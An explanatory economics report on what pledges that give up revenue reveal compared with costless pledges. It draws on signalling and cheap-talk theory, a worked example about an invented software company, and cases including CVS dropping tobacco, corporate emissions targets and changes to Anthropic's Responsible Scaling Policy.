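# What pledges that cost the pledger revenue reveal compared with costless pledges

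## What counts as a pledge that costs revenue?

Companies and investors often promise publicly to limit what they do, as when a pharmacy chain promises to stop selling cigarettes, a pension fund to sell its oil shares, or an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to withhold a system until adequate safeguards exist. Such a promise is a revenue-forgoing pledge if keeping it means giving up sales or income the pledger could otherwise have had. A costless pledge costs nothing to make and requires only what the pledger would have done anyway.

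Whether a pledge costs revenue matters because outsiders (customers, employees, regulators, shareholders) hear the promise but cannot see how much the pledger cares about keeping it. Economists call this kind of hidden trait the pledger's type. Most examples need only two types. A committed pledger, who values keeping the promise for its own sake, can put out the same press release as an opportunistic pledger, who wants only the reward that comes when others believe it.

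Calder Software, an invented company, has sales of $1,000 million a year. On one day it makes three promises: to "value safety", to publish a yearly report on how customers use its products, and to stop selling to a customer that buys $100 million of software a year, or 10% of Calder's sales.

A promise to value safety has no direct financial effect, and it is hard to name an act that would violate it. Political scientists who study election promises exclude statements this vague. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson et al. (2016) compared parties in 12 countries and included only commitments detailed enough for a researcher to check after the election whether they were kept.

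The yearly report is testable, since Calder either publishes it or does not. It costs perhaps $1 million in staff time, but this is spending rather than lost revenue, because Calder still sells $1,000 million of software to the same customers. The promise may also account for only part of that $1 million, because a company may have to produce much of the material anyway. For example, Anthropic (2026), an AI developer, promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, observe that the information in these reports looks broadly consistent with what a California law and a European code of practice already expect from such companies.

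Of the three promises, only the refusal to sell gives up revenue, but it isn't necessarily the most expensive. Spending $25 million on a report, for example, could reduce Calder's profits more than losing the customer would.

### From lost sales to net cost

Forgone revenue is the revenue the pledger would have earned without the pledge, minus what it did earn from the same source. If the shunned customer would have paid Calder $100 million a year but still pays $15 million to maintain old software, which the pledge allows, the forgone revenue is $85 million a year.

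The difficult half of that subtraction is the income Calder would have earned without the pledge, a counterfactual that people can estimate but never observe. Courts face the same problem whenever a firm sues for lost business. In *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages*, a manual for American judges, Allen, Brain and Lacerda (2025) describe the standard method as comparing the plaintiff's actual position with its position "but for" the harmful act. In one of their examples, an estate agent projects past earnings forward at the old rate of growth, and the other side replies that the property market was turning down, so the earnings would have shrunk anyway. Anyone who doubts a pledge can make the same reply. The expected forgone revenue is $50 million if Calder's customer had already begun moving to a rival and had only an even chance of renewing, and zero if the customer had already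 signed with the rival.

Losing a sale also reduces profit by less than it reduces revenue, because the seller avoids some of the costs of making the sale. Suppose first that the customer would have stayed without the pledge but buys nothing more from Calder after it, and that serving the customer costs $80 million a year in support staff, hosting and commissions. Calder's margin on those sales is 20%, so losing $100 million of sales reduces its profit by $20 million.

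That figure assumes that Calder can cut the whole $80 million, which it probably cannot do at once. Allen and colleagues point out that a firm whose sales fall abruptly can avoid fewer costs in the short run than in the long run. Calder may have leased servers for two years and may want to keep its engineers. If it can cut only $50 million in the first year, its lost profit that year is $50 million. Experts disagree about which costs a firm avoids even when they can see its accounts. In one of the manual's hypothetical cases, a manufacturer loses $10 million in machine sales, subtracts $4 million of production costs and $200,000 of sales commissions, and claims $5.8 million in lost profit. The other side also subtracts the value of the stock options that the sales manager would have received and arrives at $5 million.

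The last step is to calculate the net cost, which is the profit lost on forgone revenue minus whatever the pledge brings back in other sales, staff, capital or goodwill. The most obvious offset is sales to other buyers. Suppose Calder's support teams were fully booked and it had been turning customers away. Once the big customer leaves, others buy $60 million of the freed capacity at the same margin. Calder recovers $12 million of profit, and its net cost falls to $8 million.

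A new buyer counts as an offset only if Calder could not have served both buyers. Contract lawyers call this the "lost volume seller" problem. A post critical of the legal rule (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $20,000 for a car and then backs out. The dealer sells the car to someone else at the same price but still claims the $2,000 profit on the cancelled sale, since it could have supplied both people. The trial court in *National Controls, Inc. v. Commodore Bus. Machines, Inc* (1985) accepted a similar claim from a manufacturer whose plant could have more than doubled its output of the product in dispute. Sellers of ordinary software are like the dealer, because another copy costs almost nothing to make. But a company that sells access to scarce computing chips may fill the gap within days, in which case its refusal costs it very little.

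The pledge may also attract business. If buyers who dislike the shunned customer bring Calder $150 million of new sales at the usual margin, the company gains more than it loses.

| Calder refuses a customer worth $100 million a year ($ million) | Forgone revenue | Lost profit | Profit regained | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $80 million of costs go with the customer | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
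| Only $50 million of costs go in the first year | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Other buyers take $60 million of freed capacity | 100 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| The pledge attracts $150 million of new sales | 100 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The pledges in all four rows give up the same amount of revenue, so a headline figure for lost sales gives outsiders only a rough idea of the sacrifice.

In February 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS said it would stop selling tobacco by October. Chain Store Age's *CVS will cease tobacco sales by October* broke down the company's estimate of $2 billion in lost yearly revenue: about $1.5 billion from tobacco and $500 million from other things tobacco customers bought on the same visits. So a pledge can forgo more revenue than the dropped product brings in. Treu (2014), in *CVS pharmacies to stop selling tobacco products by October*, relayed an estimate that the $2 billion was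 1.6% of total revenue. Treu also reports that CVS's chief medical officer thought dropping tobacco would give the chain a competitive advantage in making deals with physicians. According to The Shelby Report's *CVS to Stop Selling Tobacco Products at All Locations* (2014), the company expected to lose about 17 cents a share in profit over a full year, but said it had found other opportunities that it expected to offset the loss. CVS thus forecast a large loss of revenue, a modest loss of profit and a net cost near zero. These were the company's own forecasts, and they don't establish what the decision actually cost.

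### When the cost falls

If Calder turns down a contract that nobody will offer again, it loses the profit once, but if it refuses to serve the large customer, it loses $20 million every year. At a discount rate of 10%, five of those yearly losses, each falling at the end of the year, are worth about $76 million today. Calder bears them one year at a time, so if it abandons the pledge after a year, it has lost only about $18 million in today's money.

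*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), a study of how states make their threats credible, distinguishes sunk costs from installment costs. A sunk cost is one the sender has already incurred, whatever happens later. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall in the future. For example, when a state builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Quek notes that the sender can stop paying some installments, which creates a commitment problem that sunk costs cannot have. Calder's refusal has this problem too, because Calder could reverse it later.

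In the third arrangement, tied hands, the sender suffers a loss, such as public embarrassment or a contractual penalty, only if it breaks its word. Quek adds a fourth, reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the start and can recoup by following through. Calder would incur a reducible cost if it placed $50 million with a trustee and got the money back after five years of refusing the customer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four ideas to AI and classifies public commitments to test and evaluate models as tied hands.

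Forgone revenue is a consequence of keeping a pledge, which is different from the harm a pledger may suffer for breaking one. Calder forgoes no revenue by publishing its yearly report, yet it may still suffer if it fails to publish and a newspaper notices. The refusal to sell can involve both lost revenue if the pledger keeps its promise and harm if it doesn't.

Some promises cost revenue only if a stated condition is met. The best-known examples in AI are if-then commitments. In the general form given by Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or developing the model if necessary. These commitments differ from tied hands because an event triggers the cost even though the pledger has done nothing wrong.

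The expected cost of such a promise depends on how likely the condition is. Suppose Calder promises to suspend a product that earns $60 million of profit a year if tests show that it can help criminals break into hospital computers. Someone who expects a suspension to last a year and puts the chance of one in the coming year at 10% would estimate the expected cost at $6 million. At 1%, the estimate would be $600,000. The Carnegie Endowment paper treats this as an advantage, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the promise. Those who think the capability is near expect serious protections soon, while those who think it is remote expect to pay for little beyond the testing. The dependence on likelihood also makes the pledger's motives harder for an outsider to judge, because the same words could come from a company ready for a large sacrifice or from one that never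 expects to make it.

It also matters who decides whether the condition has been met. Anthropic, which built its safety policy on if-then commitments in 2023, reported in 2026 that its models had sometimes come close to a threshold and it could not tell whether they had passed it. According to Williams and Freund, the company also said that crossing a threshold under its old policy would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, and that this gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed one.

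### Kept, weakened, withdrawn, broken

A pledge can turn out in four ways. The pledger can keep it as written, weaken it by rewriting it to require less, withdraw it by openly cancelling it, or break it by violating it while it is still in force.

Suppose that three years later, the customer Calder promised not to sell to is using Calder's software again. Calder broke the promise if it secretly sold the software through a reseller while the promise stood. It weakened the promise if it first rewrote the text to cover only "direct sales", and withdrew the promise if it first announced that it was over. In all three cases the customer gets the software and Calder gets the money, but outsiders get different amounts of warning, which affects how far they can rely on Calder's next statement. If the promise is open-ended, the most anyone can say is that Calder has kept it so far.

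Each outcome applies to a single promise, and a policy document may contain dozens. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, changed a demanding future security standard from its own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry, and kept its existing protections in place. In this report's terms, it withdrew the first promise, weakened the second and kept the third.

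Whether a pledge counts also depends on what the pledger wrote, which sometimes commits it to less than its audience assumes. The earlier policy had an escape clause, in a footnote, that would have let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Many readers had thought the pause commitment was firmer than that.

Often nobody can establish whether a pledge was kept. Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets and 320 (31%) "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no result for them, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*. Some of those firms may have met their targets, and some may have quietly dropped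 them. Their outcomes should be recorded as unknown, and counting them all as either kept or broken pledges would change the success rate a good deal.

### What a pledge reveals, and whether it lasts

Outsiders can ask two questions about Calder's refusal. The first is whether, on the day it is announced, the refusal helps them tell a committed company from an opportunistic one. A promise to value safety is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing, binds no one and can't be checked when it is made. The refusal may be a costly signal, an action that reveals a company's type because it costs one type more than another. Lost revenue alone does not make it one, because a sacrifice that both types would find equally worthwhile does not help outsiders tell them apart.

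The other question is whether the pledger will keep the promise. That depends heavily on temptation, meaning what the pledger would gain at a given moment by breaking its word, and this can change. If the shunned customer's budget triples, the profit Calder could make from it rises from $20 million a year to $60 million, and the offer may come in a year when the rest of the business is doing badly or after new owners have taken over. Calder may then break a promise it made sincerely.

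Conversely, an opportunistic company can keep a costless pledge for decades because no one ever offers it anything to break it. Costless pledges will therefore score better in a tally of kept promises unless the tally is adjusted for how much temptation each pledger faced.

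## When does giving up revenue tell outsiders something about the pledger?

The theory of costly signals comes from the economics of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they will be.

In Spence's model, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but an amount y of it costs the less productive applicants y in money and effort, and the others only half of y. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, reaching y* raises an applicant's wage by 1. Less productive applicants will not get that much education if y* is above 1, because it would cost them more than the raise. More productive applicants will get it as long as y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates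 the two groups perfectly, and the employer keeps finding that the applicants who reach it are more productive.

In *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) call this a separating equilibrium because each type sends a different signal. In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same signal, so the employer learns nothing from it. Spence pointed out that if education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice about it, so employers could not use it to tell them apart, however expensive it was.

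In the case of pledges, outsiders take the place of the employer, commitment takes the place of productivity, and the refusal to sell takes the place of education. Outsiders can learn something about a company from its refusal if a committed company loses less by refusing, all things considered, than an opportunistic one does.

### One refusal, two types

Suppose Calder's refusal to serve its large customer costs it $100 million in profit in today's money, roughly equivalent to losing $20 million a year for seven years. If Calder is committed, its owners would pay $70 million to see the promise kept, so the refusal costs them a net $30 million. If it is opportunistic, its owners place no value on keeping the promise, so the refusal costs them the full $100 million. The reward for being believed, R, might come as new customers, easier hiring or gentler treatment by regulators, and for now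 it is the same for both types.

| Reward for being believed, R ($ million) | Committed company's gain (R − 30) | Opportunist's gain (R − 100) | Who pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | −80 | Neither |
| 80 | 50 | −20 | Only the committed company |
| 150 | 120 | 50 | Both |

Below 30, neither type pledges, so outsiders can't tell which type a company is. Between 30 and 100, only the committed company pledges, so outsiders can identify its type from the pledge. Above 100, both types pledge, so outsiders again can't tell them apart, even though the pledge still costs $100 million in lost profit.

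Because R is part of what the pledge brings back, the net cost here is 100 minus R. The opportunist pledges only when the net cost is below zero, while the committed company accepts any net cost up to $70 million. So if outsiders could establish that a pledge left the company poorer, and that the company had expected this, they would have good evidence of commitment. When CVS gave up tobacco, it forecast a net cost near zero, about the point at which an opportunist would be indifferent.

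Rewards between 30 and 100 separate the two types. The width of that range, 70, equals the difference in how much they value keeping the promise. A larger loss moves the range without widening it. If the refusal cost $1,000 million and the committed company still valued keeping the promise at 70, only rewards between 930 and 1,000 would separate the types. If both types valued it at 70, no reward would separate them, however much the refusal cost.

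A small loss can also be informative. Suppose the refusal costs $10 million and the committed company still values it at $70 million. That company would pledge without any reward, because by its own reckoning it would come out $60 million ahead. The opportunist would pledge only for a reward above $10 million, so the pledge still separates the two types as long as outsiders offer less than that. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for biological signals such as courtship displays. Across a broad class of models, whether honesty is stable depends on the cost a cheat would incur, not on the cost to honest signallers, which can be zero or even negative.

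Laboratory evidence also supports this. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which a sender, secretly assigned high or low quality, chose one of two symbols. A receiver then decided whether to give the sender a prize of 1,200 forints, and earned money for giving it to high-quality senders and withholding it from the others. In some games the costlier symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the cheaper one but cost high-quality senders only 200 more, so the prize lay between the two extra costs, as an R of 80 does in the table. Senders' choices then matched their quality 71% of the time. The match fell to 56% when the costlier symbol cost everyone 1,500 more, and to 49% when both symbols cost the same. It varied only from 57% to 60% when the experimenters changed whether high-quality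 senders paid for the costlier symbol, got it free or earned money by using it. Even in the games where senders' choices matched their quality 71% of the time, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time.

### When a bigger sacrifice helps

The size of a sacrifice matters when the company can choose how much to give up. Suppose Calder can refuse any amount of business, and that the committed company always counts a dollar of lost profit as a loss of 30 cents, while the opportunist counts it as a full dollar. This satisfies the single-crossing condition, which requires each increase in the signal to cost one type less than the other. The name comes from a graph with a curve for each type, showing the combinations of sacrifice and reward that leave it equally well off. The opportunist's curve is steeper everywhere because the opportunist needs more reward for each extra dollar given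 up, so the two curves can cross only once.

At a reward of $150 million, a sacrifice of $100 million attracted both types. Outsiders could respond by believing only companies that give up more than $150 million. The opportunist would then lose by pledging, while the committed company would feel a cost of just over $45 million and still gain about $105 million. Any threshold between $150 million and $500 million would work, since the committed company drops out only when 30% of the sacrifice exceeds the reward. But demanding $400 million when $160 million would do uses up more resources without sorting companies any better, as Spence observed of education.

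But a company often can't choose exactly how much revenue to refuse. Suppose Calder can refuse either one customer, at a cost of $100 million, or a whole industry, at a cost of $600 million. At a reward of $150 million, both types would make the small refusal and neither would make the large one (30% of 600 is 180, which exceeds the reward). Spence's applicants face the same problem if they can buy only one unit of education or three, because one unit does not distinguish the better applicants and three are not worth the expense.

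### How far belief should move

Few real pledges separate the types perfectly, so outsiders have to judge how much a pledge should change their minds. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose outsiders think that 30 of every 100 companies like Calder are committed. All 30 make the pledge, and so do one in five of the 70 opportunists, which is 14. Of the 44 companies that pledge, 30 are committed, so the chance that any one of them is committed is

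0.30 × 1 / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 68%.

If the pledge is free and all 100 companies make it, 30 of the 100 pledgers are committed, and belief stays at 30%.

How much a pledge changes belief depends on how much more often committed companies pledge than opportunists do. In the first case they pledge five times as often. If half the committed companies and a tenth of the opportunists pledged, the ratio would be the same, and belief would again rise to 68%. The pledge's cost affects belief only by changing how often each group pledges.

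Silence is also informative, but usually less than it first appears. In the first case, all 56 silent companies are opportunists. If 10 of the 30 committed companies had also stayed silent, perhaps because they had no suitable customer to refuse, the probability that a company is committed would be 20 out of 34 (59%) if it pledged and 10 out of 66 (15%) if it stayed silent.

The table assumed that outsiders pay the full reward to anyone who pledges. More realistically, they pay less when they are less sure the pledger is sincere, so some opportunists may pledge while others don't. Suppose being believed with certainty is worth $147 million, the reward shrinks in proportion to belief, and a silent company gets nothing. If one opportunist in five pledges, belief is 68% and the pledge earns about $100 million, which is just what it costs an opportunist. If more pledged, belief would fall and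 they would lose money. If all of them pledged, belief would be 30%, and the full reward would have to exceed about $333 million for them to profit. As the reward grows, a costly pledge therefore tends to become less informative before it becomes uninformative.

The reward also depends on whether outsiders expect the pledge to mean anything. If they dismiss every refusal as a publicity stunt and pay nothing for it, no company in the example refuses a customer, and outsiders never see the evidence that would correct them. Beliefs can also go untested in Spence's model, when the employer requires so much education for the top wage that nobody gets any. Kreps and Sobel describe an argument against the outsiders' scepticism, called the intuitive criterion. If outsiders could never offer a reward of more than $80 million, an opportunist would always lose money on a refusal that costs it $100 million.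 Anyone who sees such a refusal should therefore conclude that it came from a committed company.

### Burning money and giving it away

Calder could also sacrifice $100 million by burning it in public. Economists call this burned money, which Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, defines as a signal whose cost does not vary with the sender's type. A committed company values the burning itself no more than an opportunist does, so each would lose the same $100 million. If both also expect the same reward, they have the same reason to burn the money, and outsiders can't tell from the burning which type Calder is.

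Burned money can still reveal type if the types differ in what they gain from being believed. Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) showed this by adding the option of burning money to the standard model of cheap talk. *Money talks* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) tests a version of this model in the laboratory. The sender's type is a number, t, between 0 and 10. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to t, and the sender wants one higher by a fixed amount, b. Every sender is therefore tempted to exaggerate, but a high type gains more from a high action than a low type does, because raising the action soon takes it past the level a low type wants.

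Suppose each type t burns 2 × b × t. If b is 1, type 3 burns 6 and type 8 burns 16. A sender who posed as a slightly higher type would gain at a rate of 2b per unit of exaggeration and burn more money at the same rate, so no one profits from pretending, and the receiver can infer the type exactly from the amount burned. Kartik later found an error in the main theorem of Austen-Smith and Banks but confirmed that full revelation remains possible.

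People in the experiment burned much less money than this. They preferred free messages, and high types started burning money only when their interests diverged further from the receiver's. Burning money still gained them some credibility.

Being believed might be worth more to a committed company than to an opportunist, because the committed company expects to keep the trust it earns. If trust is worth $150 million to the committed company and only $80 million to an opportunist that expects exposure within a few years, then burning $100 million separates them, since only the committed company would come out ahead. A refusal to sell doesn't need this difference, because the committed company also cares about what the refusal does, such as keeping its software from certain users. It therefore matters which revenue a company gives up. A company that says it cares about surveillance but gives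 up unrelated revenue is close to burning money.

Corporate giving lies somewhere between the two. *A Model of Corporate Philanthropy*, by Fisman, Heal and Nair, assumes that some entrepreneurs care only about profit, while others also care about how their business affects other people. Giving is a greater sacrifice for the first kind, so donations can help outsiders tell the two kinds apart. Customers who can't judge a product's quality can take a donation as a sign that the owner is reluctant to cut corners. The argument assumes that owners who are generous to charities are also scrupulous with customers, but an owner could easily be one without the other.

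In *Winning Us with Trifles*, Luo, Kaul and Seo found that American oil companies that gave more to charity went on to have more oil spills, and that donations worked somewhat like insurance for a company's reputation. Such insurance is worth most to companies that expect to need it. Suppose the goodwill from a $100 million sacrifice is worth $120 million to a company that expects an accident and $20 million to one that doesn't. The first company will make the sacrifice even if it cares only about profit, while the second won't, even if its commitment makes the sacrifice feel like only $30 million. Outsiders who took the sacrifice as a sign of commitment would then get the two companies backwards.

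### How the inference goes wrong

Giving up revenue often reveals little because the reward for it is too large. Spence noted that if education paid too well relative to its cost, everyone would get it and it might stop working as a signal. Lev, Petrovits and Radhakrishnan found in *How Corporate Charitable Contributions Enhance Revenue Growth* that charitable giving by American public companies from 1989 to 2000 predicted later revenue, particularly at firms selling mainly to individual consumers. A consumer brand's sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence than the same sacrifice by a company whose customers don't care, though higher revenue doesn't prove that the donations paid for themselves. Public praise has the same drawback, since it makes pledges attractive to dishonest companies as well as honest ones.

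Another problem is that the person who decides on the pledge may bear little of its cost. Suppose Calder's chief executive owns 1% of its shares. A $100 million loss costs the executive $1 million, and favourable press or a seat on a prestigious board may easily be worth more than that. *Corporate Philanthropy as Signaling and Co-optation* (Shapira, 2012) describes managers who use shareholders' money for their own ends, for instance by donating to the favourite charities of the directors meant to supervise them. Workers may also lose out, as when a company closes the division that served the shunned customer. A refusal is better evidence about the people in charge when it noticeably reduces their own pay or the value of their shares.

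The companies most and least able to cut emissions may also make the same pledge for different reasons. Chan, Moreau and Wang, in *The Economics of Decarbonization Commitments*, measured firms' capacity to cut emissions by how easily they could put their physical assets to other uses. Firms with the most adaptable assets and firms with the least adaptable were both more likely to adopt climate targets than those in between. Their explanation is that adaptable firms commit because cutting emissions is cheap for them, while the least adaptable set aspirational targets to gain legitimacy. An outsider can therefore infer little about a company's capacity from such a pledge without also knowing something about its assets.

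### Strong types that see no need to signal

Some committed companies may choose not to pledge. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school*, call this countersignalling. It can happen only if there are at least three types of company and outsiders have some other information about them.

In their example, low, medium and high job applicants are worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer, and there are as many low applicants as high ones. Medium and high applicants have good school grades, and low ones would have to lie to claim them. The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss, who recommends all of the high applicants, half of the medium ones and none of the low ones. Suppose the employer assumes that only medium applicants boast about their grades. A medium applicant gets 700 by boasting. Keeping quiet gives an even chance of passing for high or low, which is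 worth 650 on average, so boasting is better. A high applicant can count on the recommendation, and gets 900 by keeping quiet but only 700 by boasting. Low applicants also keep quiet, as long as lying would cost them at least 300. The employer then uses the recommendation to tell the high applicants from the low ones.

Feltovich and colleagues tested a similar game on students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, and made it harder by paying high types a small bonus for getting good grades. When the other information about players was pure noise, 11 of 12 high types chose good grades in the final round. When it was informative, 7 of 16 did, although the theory predicted none would. Players had therefore moved only partly towards the predicted behaviour, and results varied considerably between sessions.

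A company with a long public record of turning down questionable work may be in the position of the high applicant. If it announces a new refusal, people may wonder why it suddenly feels the need to reassure them. A company with a middling reputation needs to speak up, because outsiders might otherwise confuse it with the worst. So the absence of a costly pledge is poor evidence against a company that outsiders already have good reason to trust, but that excuse doesn't apply to a company they know nothing else about.

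### Wealth, patience and bad news

A costly pledge can separate companies by a trait unrelated to sincerity, such as wealth. Suppose losing $100 million would force a struggling company to borrow on bad terms, bringing the total cost to $180 million. Even if the company is committed and values the promise at $70 million, it needs a reward of more than $110 million to pledge. A rich opportunist needs only $100 million, so at a reward of $105 million, only the opportunist pledges.

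Shapira argues that investors can reasonably read a large, unexpected rise in corporate donations as a sign that managers expect plenty of cash, since they would otherwise be reluctant to give it away. That is useful to a shareholder but does not show a campaigner whether the managers care about the cause. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, raises the possibility that expensive signals of good intent are incompatible with competitive success for companies building AI. If so, the companies that send them may be the ones with a comfortable lead, and the lack of a signal from a company that is struggling to keep up is weaker evidence of its intentions.

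Shapira thinks giving may also reveal patience. Suppose Calder loses the $100 million now and gets a reward of $140 million in five years. To an opportunist that discounts the future at 5% a year, the reward is worth about $110 million today, so the pledge pays. To one that discounts at 15%, it is worth about $70 million, so the pledge doesn't pay. A committed company would pledge at either rate. Outsiders who see the pledge can therefore rule out the impatient opportunist but not the patient one. That may be enough for a customer who wants a supplier that won't cheat on quality for a quick profit, but not for someone who needs the promise kept after the reward has arrived.

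A pledge may also reveal that the pledger expects the business to decline. Outsiders might estimate that Calder is giving up $100 million, when its sales staff know that the customer is about to switch to a rival and that the loss will be only $20 million. Even an opportunist would then pledge for any reward above $20 million, so outsiders would be wrong to assume that only a committed company would accept less than $100 million. This is a particular risk with pledges to leave a whole line of business, because the company usually knows more about that business's prospects than anyone else. A campaigner may think Calder acted out of conscience while an investor thinks it expects sales to fall, and a drop in its share price on the day of the announcement would be consistent with either explanation.

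## Can a pledge that costs nothing still be informative?

If sincere and opportunistic companies gain equally from being believed, neither a free pledge nor burned money helps outsiders tell them apart. But sometimes being believed would hurt an opportunist, and then outsiders can use a free pledge to distinguish them.

Suppose Calder is hiring engineers and can either announce that it will never take military work or say nothing. The announcement would attract engineers who accept lower pay to avoid such work, saving Calder $10 million. If Calder is committed, it keeps the whole saving. If it plans to bid for a military contract next year, those engineers will resign when it does, and replacing them will cost $25 million, so it does better by staying silent. Calder therefore makes the announcement only if it is committed, even though the announcement itself costs nothing in either case.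 If replacing the engineers cost only $4 million, Calder would make the announcement whether or not it was committed, and recruits would learn nothing from it.

### When interests partly coincide

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, developed the standard model of cheap talk, to which Austen-Smith and Banks later added burned money. In the model, the sender of a free message reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. These messages can carry more information when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer.

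Suppose a hospital group is deciding how much patient data to store with Calder, on a scale from 0 to 10. The group wants to store exactly the right amount, t, which depends on how careful Calder is. Calder knows t, but the group thinks every value is equally likely. Calder charges by volume, so it wants the group to store t + 1. It doesn't want more than that because it would suffer too if it lost data it couldn't protect.

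Calder can't credibly give the exact figure. If the hospitals believed any number it gave, it would say 6 when t was 5. But it can credibly choose between two messages, "basic security" and "high security", if it uses the first when t is below 3 and the second otherwise. The hospitals then store 1.5 or 6.5, the middle of each range. When t is 2, Calder would like them to store 3, but saying "high security" would make them store 6.5, which is further from 3 than 1.5 is, so it truthfully says "basic security".

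If Calder wanted the hospitals to store 2 more than the right amount, the dividing line would fall from 3 to 1, and the hospitals would learn very little from "high security". If it wanted 2.5 or more above the right amount, no free message would be informative. If it wanted only 0.5 more, it could credibly distinguish three ranges.

Shared interests make informative messages possible but don't guarantee them. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that these games also always have a "babbling equilibrium", in which the receiver ignores the message. If nobody listens to Calder, it has no reason to choose its words carefully, so nobody has a reason to start listening.

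Costless messages can help even when the sender always wants the same thing. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. The buyer will take at most one and doesn't know which is better. Advice to "buy something" would be useless, but the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and naming it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The statement is credible because praising one good makes the other look worse.

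### The hidden cost of a green claim

Yao and Zhao (2025), in *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks*, apply a similar idea to companies that call themselves green. They assume that a company cares only about its share price, that the claim is free and that nobody can check it. Investors are unsure about both how green the company is and its future cash flow, and they may take a green claim as bad news about the cash flow. A company may therefore have a reason not to make the claim, so the claim can still be informative.

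Suppose half of all companies will earn $110 a share and half will earn $90. Each also has a green score, spread evenly from 0 to 100 and unrelated to its earnings. Half of investors will pay $8 extra for a share in a company that they expect to score at least 70, which adds $4 to its price. Suppose also that high earners claim to be green only if they score above 60, and low earners only if they score above 40.

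| | Share that are high earners | Expected earnings per share | Green premium | Share price | Average green score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be green | 40% | $98 | $4 | $102 | 74 |
| Stays silent | 60% | $102 | $0 | $102 | 26 |

The claim adds a $4 premium to the share price but lowers investors' estimate of earnings by $4 a share, so no company can raise its share price by changing its message. Investors still learn a lot about green scores. Claims are informative only if investors are unsure enough about earnings. If high and low earners differed by only $3 a share, even investors who took every green claim as proof of low earnings would mark the price down by less than the premium, and every company would make the claim.

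Companies might not follow this pattern, because both messages lead to the same price and they gain nothing by choosing one over the other. Wolitzky raises this doubt about models in which the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is. A chief executive who slightly enjoys talking about the environment could do so whatever the company's green score.

Yao and Zhao tested the model on 4,457 American public companies by counting environmental phrases in managers' presentations on quarterly earnings calls from 2008 to 2023. Companies that talked more about the environment later did slightly worse. One standard deviation more talk was associated with earnings growth about 11 percentage points lower over two years, which was only 0.026 of a standard deviation because growth varied so much between companies. Their earnings also fell short of what analysts had forecast before the calls, so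 the talk seems to have contained new information.

The evidence that the talk was true is weaker. Yao and Zhao had no direct measure of how green the companies were, so they looked at whether institutional investors from countries with strong environmental records bought more shares in companies that talked more. Among the fifth of companies with the most disagreement between analysts about earnings, one standard deviation more talk was associated with a rise of about 0.5 percentage points in those investors' holdings over two years. Among the fifth with the least disagreement, the rise was about 0.1 points and could easily have been chance. The difference fits the model, but investors can also buy shares because of a false claim.

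Lovo (2026), in *Discussion on Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks*, called the paper's answer "rather convincing" but pointed out that the paper had not tested the link to actual environmental performance. Lovo also suggested that companies may be spending real money on sustainability and announcing it in terms that investors can check. The spending lowers their earnings, and green investors buy their shares. If so, the data show that investors respond to costly signals, not that free claims are credible.

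### Do people keep promises that cost nothing to make?

These models assume that senders will lie whenever they gain from it, but many people don't. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of people in California play a game that resembles hiring. If the employer doesn't hire the worker, each gets $5. If a hired worker slacks, the worker gets $14 and the employer gets nothing. A worker who makes an effort gets $10, and the employer has a five in six chance of getting $12 but otherwise gets nothing. Effort therefore costs the worker $4, and an employer who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the worker slacked.

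Without messages, 44% of workers chose to make an effort, compared with 67% when workers could first send the employer a written note. In another version, where each player got $7 if the employer didn't hire, allowing these notes raised the share of workers who made an effort from 25% to 49%. Notes from employers to workers made no significant difference.

The notes also helped employers decide whom to trust. In the $7 version, 20 of the 24 workers who promised to make an effort did so, compared with 4 of the 25 who didn't promise. Hiring a worker who had promised was therefore worth about $8.30 on average, compared with $7 for not hiring and $1.60 for hiring a worker who hadn't promised. Across both versions, 73% of the workers who made an effort had promised to, compared with 26% of those who slacked. If a company's free pledge were equally informative, it would raise an outsider's belief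 that the company was committed from 30% to 55%. In the earlier example, Calder's $100 million refusal raised it to 68%.

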